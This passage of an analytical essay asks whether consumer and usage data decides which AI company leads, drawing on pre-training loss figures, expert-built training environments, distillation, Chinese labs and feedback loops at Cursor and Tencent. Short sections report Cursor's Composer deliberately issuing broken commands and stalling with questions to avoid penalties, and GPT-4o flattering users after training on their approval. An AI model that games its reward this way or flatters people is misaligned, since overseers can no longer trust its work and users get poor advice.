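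The numbers in the table come from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which took them from the two companies' charts. The capability scores are from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so they differ from Epoch AI's. Each company measures error on its own text, so OpenAI's errors are not comparable with Anthropic's.

| Model | Pre-training error | Capability score |
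|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that later training produced 18 months of improvement. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's trend fits this pattern. Models trained to reason at length improved by 14 points a year, and other models improved by 6.

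This poses a difficulty for the data-scale hypothesis. The scaling-law estimate of what Facebook's posts could add covered only pre-training error, and the largest gains here for more than a year came from sources other than pre-training.

Pre-training has since become important again. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki credits the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI systems doing some of the work. He does not list new data as a cause. Ability also does not rise steadily as error falls. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's error had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, without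 a matching acceleration in capability.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that most of the growth in capability in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computation. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training runs, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

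At the efficient ratio in Hoffmann's work, about 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations would train a model of roughly 900 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens of text, well within the public supply. A frontier model of this size therefore need not depend on private data. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this, so we can't infer from this estimate how much Anthropic used.

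Defenders of the consumer-data argument can fairly object that "algorithmic progress" is a loose category. When a laboratory gets more from the same computation by removing bad pages from its training data or writing better practice problems, analysts usually count the gain as a better algorithm. Some of the progress Kaplan describes is therefore probably progress in data, but a company can choose and make data well without billions of users.

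Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run.

### Tasks written by experts

Problems with known answers cover only a small part of what professionals do, so laboratories pay people to write more problems. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers for this work. The industry uses the term "environment" for a task together with its materials, tools and scoring method.

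机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. If an expert writes one good task a week, as Mechanize expects of its engineers, and that week costs $5,000, $1 billion would buy 200,000 tasks. Laboratories evidently think that many tasks are worth the money, even though Kuaishou's recommendation model trains on 18 billion examples every day.

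This kind of training now takes a much larger share of computation. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Pre-training's share would fall from 67 to 7 percent. If total computing power grew more than tenfold over the same period, the amount used for pre-training would still increase.

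Buying expert tasks does not give a lasting advantage either. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and environments, and the sellers often offer them to others for far less a few months later. A company that can wait gets much the same training at a lower price. Google and Meta can buy from the same sellers. Expert tasks therefore remove much of the barrier that consumer data was supposed to create, although money and timing remain barriers.

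The environments also have to score work correctly. Kaplan warned that an oversight in how an environment awards points can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the job, and heavy training makes the fault worse. Clicks have a similar weakness, because a model trained on them may learn what attracts attention. But an engineer can inspect and repair a few thousand environments.

### Learning from experience

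David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, have taken this argument much further. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argued that learning from human data is approaching its limits. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality text. More fundamentally, text contains only what people already know, so imitating it does not lead directly to new theorems or drugs.

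As an alternative to learning from human data, Silver and Sutton proposed that a system act, see what happens and learn from the result. Such a system produces its own data, which gets harder as the system gets better. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They expected the amount of data from this kind of experience eventually to far exceed the amount of human data. They also wanted systems to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to be rewarded according to measurable events in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

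If they are right, a store of consumer data is losing value. Old search logs and posts record only what people did, so a system cannot learn from them what would have happened if it had tried something else.

Pachocki's account of AI is the most direct objection. He says that pre-training on a very large body of data creates intelligence, and that reinforcement learning is one of several ways to draw out abilities the model already has. DeepSeek's experiment is consistent with this, because its model had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began. A randomly initialized model would almost never reach the right answer, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

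Silver and Sutton's approach works best where results come quickly and are easy to measure. Silver can point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, without any human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can easily play millions of games. A treatment for a chronic illness, by contrast, may take years to show its effect and can't be tested millions of times. It remains uncertain how far skill learned in areas like Go carries over to other intellectual work.

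Their argument also gives consumer companies a chance. Their examples of rewards from the world include a person's heart rate, sleep and exam results, which an AI health adviser or tutor could try to improve. Companies that make phones and watches, or run services that people use all day, are well placed to collect such signals. But they would have to collect most of them anew, while the system was giving advice and could measure whether it worked.

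Kaplan's table provides some support for each side. The rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much a model can gain from practice on a fixed base, and Fable 5.2 combined further practice with a much better base. Pachocki disagrees with Silver and Sutton about human text and machine experience, and records of clicks and purchases are neither of these.

### China's data advantage

China is a separate test of the consumer-data argument, because people applied it to the whole country. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, set it out in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought the great discoveries behind deep learning had already been made and the next stage would be applying them. Among companies with good engineers and enough computing power, he argued, the one with the most data would have the best system. He compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil.

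Lee's case rested on both the number of Chinese Internet users and the kind of data they produced. They paid for groceries, ordered meals, hired bicycles and booked doctors through their phones, so Chinese companies recorded what people did in the physical world as well as what they clicked. He wrote that mobile payments in China exceeded those in the United States by 50 to one.

Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, disputed the comparison of data to oil in "Much Ado About Data" (2019). A barrel of oil can power almost any engine, but data is useful mainly for the task it describes. Sheehan separated the quantity of data from its depth, quality, diversity and accessibility. China did well on depth, because its apps recorded so much about each person. American companies did better on diversity, because they had users all over the world, whereas Chinese companies' users were mostly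 Chinese.

Evidence from language models supports Sheehan's view. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the content on the Web, and that WeChat and Rednote, two of China's largest social apps, block outside crawlers. Chinese companies also have little reason to share data. As a result, Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, Internet data.

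The contest within China is closer. Alibaba runs huge shopping sites, Tencent owns WeChat, and ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. These are the scores of the four highest-ranked Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index as of 7 June 2026, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing | Qwen3.7 Max | 56.6 |
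| MiniMax | AI | M3 | 54.7 |
| Xiaomi | Phones and appliances | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek | AI | V4 Pro | 51.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led the ranking with a score of 61.4. Neither Tencent nor ByteDance had a model in the top 14, although Tencent can read public WeChat articles that other companies cannot crawl.

The order changed six weeks later, when Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K3. The model scored 57 on a revised version of the index. Taboga reports that it ranked third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and therefore ahead of every model from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August, Willison (2026) marvelled at Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which came within one point of DeepSeek's newest V4 Pro, a model with about 60 times as many parameters.

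Alibaba is therefore the best Chinese example for the consumer-data argument. It is ahead of DeepSeek on most of this evidence, and its small model is very efficient. But Alibaba also sells cloud computing and employs many AI researchers, and Tencent and ByteDance have not matched it despite having at least as much data about people's daily lives. Moonshot also passed Alibaba for a few weeks, which should not have been possible if shopping records had made the difference.

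Investors seem to think that a big consumer business protects a company's profits. In the three days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 and 17 percent, while Alibaba lost 0.7 percent and Tencent 1.3 percent. Taboga suggests that large companies can make money from AI through their existing customers and services, whoever has the best model. He warns that other news also affected share prices on those days. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

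Computing power explains the gap between American and Chinese models better than data does. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average, and reports that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power. In fairness to Lee, he was mostly writing about payments, translation, face recognition and self-driving cars. He thought general intelligence needed further breakthroughs, and that Google was the company most likely to make one.

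### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation complicates the Chinese results. In distillation, a company sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's maker may have spent heavily on licensed books and expert tasks, and the answers contain some of what its model learned from them, so the other company can benefit from that data without ever seeing it.

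According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to estimate how much distillation helps. Given the usual relation between computing power and capability, a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which would leave a gap close to the one Epoch AI observed. The estimate rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments in training small models on R1's answers. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following a leader is larger, since followers also copy proven methods and buy old environments cheaply.

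Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, including about 13 million by MiniMax, which focused on programming by AI agents. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba later gathered 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's total would be about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of Inkling's training set. Alibaba has some of the world's largest shopping records, but it still went to great trouble to get this modest amount of text showing how a stronger model writes code.

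Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to copy by hiding the models' full reasoning and trying to detect bulk collection. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Programming ability is particularly hard to protect, because customers have to see the code and the commands the model runs. Anyone who has these can test the code, keep what works and continue training with reinforcement learning.

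Distillation weakens the case for consumer data, because competitors can gain some of the benefit of an exclusive collection by training on the outputs of the model built with it. It also makes DeepSeek and Moonshot weaker evidence, since their success may owe something to American models and so cannot show what a laboratory could achieve alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are better examples. A company that relies on copying needs a competitor ahead of it, so distillation can help it get close to the leader but is a poor way to take the lead.

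### What the consumer giants supplied

Defenders can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were never really independent of the large companies. Grogan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Taboga notes that Amazon now has a stake in both laboratories. Much of the money went back to the investors as payment for cloud computing, and Anthropic has committed to buying Amazon's chips.

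These companies rely just as heavily on Google's research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that replacing older neural networks with the transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference, which increased as models grew. It also highlights the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Google researchers developed the transformer, and Google's DeepMind made the 2022 correction.

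Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied money, machines and published ideas, so the rise of the laboratories is less of a victory for small companies than it looks. But this help does little for the consumer-data argument, because as far as anyone has disclosed, it did not include customers' search logs, email or shopping records. Microsoft and Amazon also earn much of their profit from business software and cloud services. Serving consumers may have helped Google pay for the transformer, but Google published it for anyone to use.

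### An unfinished race

Leading in late 2026 is also different from building general intelligence first. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked whether Fable 5.2 counts as general intelligence and answered "almost". His standard, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was matching most human experts in most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with lights into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games. But he found that it still falls well behind people on some parts of many kinds of work.

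Google could still take the lead. It topped a major index in early November, and later that month thezvi's *AI #196* reported remarkably positive reactions to its newer Gemini Neon. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If the leaders slow down and others do not, the order could change for reasons unrelated to data.

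Other evidence suggests that the present leaders may pull away. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, on a scale where Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, so public rankings understate what the company has. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. This feedback loop resembles the one Kelly imagined for search, but the company's own models and researchers drive it, so it needs no consumers. Google can run the same kind of loop, and outsiders know less about its unreleased models.

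The defenders can still point out that OpenAI and Anthropic now have hundreds of millions of users, who bring them questions, documents and code. The laboratories reached the frontier without that data, but they may need it to stay there.

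## Conversations with AI products as training data

A newer form of the consumer-data argument relies on records of people using AI products rather than on search logs and old posts. On this view, the company with the most users will pull ahead because it sees the most corrections and finished work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) call such data a "strategic moat". They built their system for Tencent's coding assistant and suggest that learning from use could eventually make pre-training on public text less central, because most people never publish how they solve problems at work. In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) likewise argues that AI laboratories have used up most of the public Internet and now want their customers' know-how. He co-founded a privacy software company, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

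### Why a correction may teach more than a post

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant for code that calculates a customer's age, and the model's code subtracts the year of birth from the current year. The programmer adds a check for whether the birthday has passed. The log now holds the request, the surrounding code, the model's mistake and a version that somebody was willing to use. An old post about programming might contain good code, but it would rarely show the original request or any earlier mistakes. Much of the post would also cover material the model had already learned, whereas a correction shows something the model got wrong.

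A bare acceptance or rejection carries less information. If people accept 30 percent of suggestions, each decision carries about 0.88 bits by the formula used earlier for clicks. That is six times as much as a click at a 2 percent rate, but still less than one token of text. A rewritten suggestion can carry much more because it is made of tokens. A completed task can show the sequence of steps that led to a result someone kept.

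### From a logged session to a training example

Dong and colleagues' system turns editing sessions into training examples in roughly these steps:

1. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software records the code before and after the cursor. These two blocks mark the edges of a gap.
2. The programmer accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion and goes on typing. The software follows what happens in the gap.
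3. When the programmer moves to another file or alters one of the two blocks, the software takes whatever is in the gap as the finished version.
4. The finished version often runs well past the next step. A stronger language model trims it to something a person could check in seconds, such as one line or one function call, without changing its logic.
5. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information.
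6. Training raises the probability of the trimmed version, given the code on either side. The error is the same −log *p* measure as in pre-training.

A coding model should sometimes suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, the best mixture had one example with no suggestion for every ten with code, and a larger share of examples with no suggestion made the model withhold help too often.

The team started from a DeepSeek coding model with 6.7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on 500 billion tokens of code. The table compares a version trained on a fixed set of human examples with the version trained on users' refinements.

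| Users | Measure | Fixed examples | Users' refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff | Suggestions accepted | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud staff | Share of code written by the AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Outside users | Suggestions accepted | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Outside users | Share of code written by the AI | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The results for outside users show that the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. But acceptance among staff rose by nearly two fifths, while the share of code the AI wrote rose by less than a tenth, so much of the improvement may have come from making fewer or shorter bad suggestions. The staff figures also cover five months in which the team kept refining its methods, so some of the gain came from better filtering.

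Dong and colleagues deliberately gave little weight to standard programming tests because, they argue, these miss the messiness of real projects. That is reasonable for a company improving a product, but it leaves no evidence that the model became better at anything except completing code. In a separate Python test, the model's output generally got closer to real code, with some irregularities, as the team went from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. They conclude that improvement can continue indefinitely, but this range is narrow for such a broad conclusion.

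The experiment also needed surprisingly few users. The assistant had just over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. Even if only one request in a hundred had passed the filtering, two days would have been enough to collect the 50,000 examples.

### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has a much larger supply of user feedback. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports more than 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor turns programmers' responses to the suggestions into a reward for training the model.

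In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

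This method requires reactions to the current model's own suggestions. An older model would have made different ones, so an archive of last year's sessions would be much less useful for this purpose. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects responses and trains again, in a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Interrupting programmers less often improved the product, but the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. The figures do not show that it could write code it could not write before.

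Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that engineers can easily simulate a computer for a model to practise on, but not the person giving it instructions. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate that person. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens, converts people's responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions.

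In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, both modest gains. Cursor found users' responses noisy enough to require large batches, which favours a product with many users.

Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Engineers found and fixed both faults. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to notice, since a person trying to get work done will complain, while a simulated test would only show a higher score.

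### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects opinions about answers, rather than the reactions to work that coding assistants collect. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank models publicly. Developers can learn from the prompts and votes, so the site offers an unusual chance to measure how useful preference data is.

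In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received 29.7 percent. Companies got more data if the site showed their models more often or let them test several versions privately. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

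To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model on about 166,000 examples each, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o in place of human voters. They also ran each version on MMLU, the exam-style test.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama | MMLU score |
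|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score fell slightly. The Arena examples replaced other training data, so a company that added them instead might avoid the drop. Even so, the gain was specific to the kind of question and answer that Arena collects. Some of the questions were also repeats. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

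Doing better on these questions is arguably worth something, since real people asked them and many involve programming or mathematics. But GPT-4o was judging which answers people would prefer, and people don't always prefer the more correct answer. MMLU has limits too, because a short round of later training would be unlikely to add the knowledge it tests. Still, the experiment shows that preference data can move a company far up a ranking without a matching gain elsewhere. Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, which still disappointed.

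### When users rewarded flattery

Training a model on users' approval can make it too eager to please, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reinforcement learning for a chatbot combines several rewards, so giving more weight to one leaves less for the others. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to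 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the company released it although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its early assessment was that changes to memory and fresher data may have contributed alongside the feedback buttons.

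More users would not have solved this, because the problem was what users preferred. Ten times as many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would only have measured that preference more precisely. Code gives a more reliable signal because it has to run, but Dong and colleagues warn that even a programmer's final version may be a temporary fix that nobody should imitate.

### Who may train on what

Companies can train on people's chats with AI products much more freely than on their email. King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats and customer data from their other products. The policies were often vague, and OpenAI's rules were spread over at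 least six documents.

The finding fits Anthropic's later policy better than its earlier one. Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users switched the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The company changed this in autumn 2025. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asks people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it can train on their chats, and the choice also covers programming sessions in Claude Code. It keeps users' data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Users still control whether Anthropic trains on their conversations, according to the summary of its July 2026 revision in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

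OpenAI trains on individuals' content unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026. This also applies to Plus and Pro subscribers (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). The content may include prompts, the model's replies, images and files (OpenAI).

OpenAI and Anthropic treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI does not train on what business customers submit unless they opt in, and Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover them. In the newer argument, the most valuable records are of skilled people doing real jobs, and much of that work takes place under business contracts. A company with a hundred million chats about holidays and homework may still lack such records, which is partly why Meta started recording its own employees.

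Chavez argues that the exclusion of business data from training is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's contract lets the company use de-identified, aggregated business data to improve its services, and OpenAI has published an analysis of 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, matched with their financial results. An analysis like that can show a company which products to build or which skills to train, even if it never trains a model on the messages.

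Chavez's other example is the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which OpenAI solved in September 2026. Two mathematicians had been working on it with OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. Two days later, it said a review had ruled out any influence from the prompts of one of them, Tristan Buckmaster. OpenAI says rumours of a breakthrough led it to set about 10,000 agents to work on the problem. If so, OpenAI got the useful information, that the problem might now be solvable, from rumours.

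### Whether the loop protects a leader

When a company uses users' corrections to improve its AI, scale should matter most for unusual situations, as it does in web search. Suppose a company wants to know whether a change raises the share of suggestions that users accept from 30 to 31 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 33,000 suggestions from each version. If every request produced a suggestion, Tencent's assistant would supply enough in about 35 minutes and Cursor's Tab in about 15 seconds, a difference that hardly matters. For a situation that arises once in 10,000 requests, the same test would take Tencent about eight months and Cursor less than two days.

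Users can also become harder for rivals to win over. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a business that builds an application on one developer's model and later gets the chance to switch to a rival's. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to adapt that model again. For example, if adaptation costs $100,000 in the first year and $60,000 in the second, while adapting a newer rival would cost $80,000, the business stays with the first model. But if three quarters of the $40,000 saving carries over to the rival, adapting the rival costs only $50,000, and the business switches. The first developer may cut its price early on so that the business builds up experience with its model.

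That loop keeps customers without making the model more capable, since Xu and colleagues hold the model's quality fixed. It also depends on how much of the experience is specific to one model. They note that Cursor combines models from several developers, so at least some applications are built to make switching models easy.

Rivals have several ways to obtain a similar signal:

- They can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's training that counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance and ten seconds without one as rejection.
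- They can replace the user's judgement. GitHub found that good examples alone could not teach its model what makes an edit bad. It built an automatic grader, which let it train on a much larger body of code that nobody had labelled.
- They can buy the data. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, as reported by Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

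The price suggests that usage data is valuable, though it also covered a popular product and its staff. Cursor (2026) emphasized that it would gain access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, so a company with an enormous supply of usage data evidently still needed computing power. Combining the two businesses also raised questions about consent. Cursor's staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training (The Information, *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*).

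Several companies can run such loops at once. Besides the gains at Tencent and Cursor, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate from a custom model refined with developers' feedback. Dong and colleagues think base models are becoming more alike, which would make usage data the main remaining difference between products. But if companies with very different numbers of users end up with similar models, the number of users cannot be what makes a model good.

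### Whether the most users meant the best model

ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025 and more than half of the American chatbot market, according to figures King and colleagues cite. OpenAI has stayed at or near the frontier, as the argument implies it should, but it has not built clearly better models than Anthropic. Meta AI received 12 percent of chatbot queries in mid-2025, which probably made it the second or third most used chatbot, yet Meta's models were well behind at the time.

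Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored close to OpenAI's o1, in February 2025, before it began training on chats by default, so it reached the frontier with little of this data. It has moved further ahead since changing that policy, and the data may have helped, but it improved much else over the same period. OpenAI says that people's conversations improve its models' general capabilities, and Anthropic says they will improve reasoning, but neither company gives a measurement.

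A defender can reply that the kind of use matters more than the number of users, and that programming sessions are worth far more than small talk. Grok, the model family that Cursor develops with SpaceX's AI unit, is a good test of this. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how programmers and AI agents work together, a large amount even by the standards of pre-training. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, its makers claimed that it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the largest and latest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

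The successor, Grok 4.7, did better. These scores, in percent, come from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (CursorBench 4.0) | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Long tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
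| Legal work (Harvey) | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok came first in electrical engineering and law, where records of programmers at work should help least. It did not come first in any of the three tests closest to Cursor's business, but it was competitive in all three, and the data may have helped it catch up. Cursor attributes the improvement over Grok 4.6 to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours.
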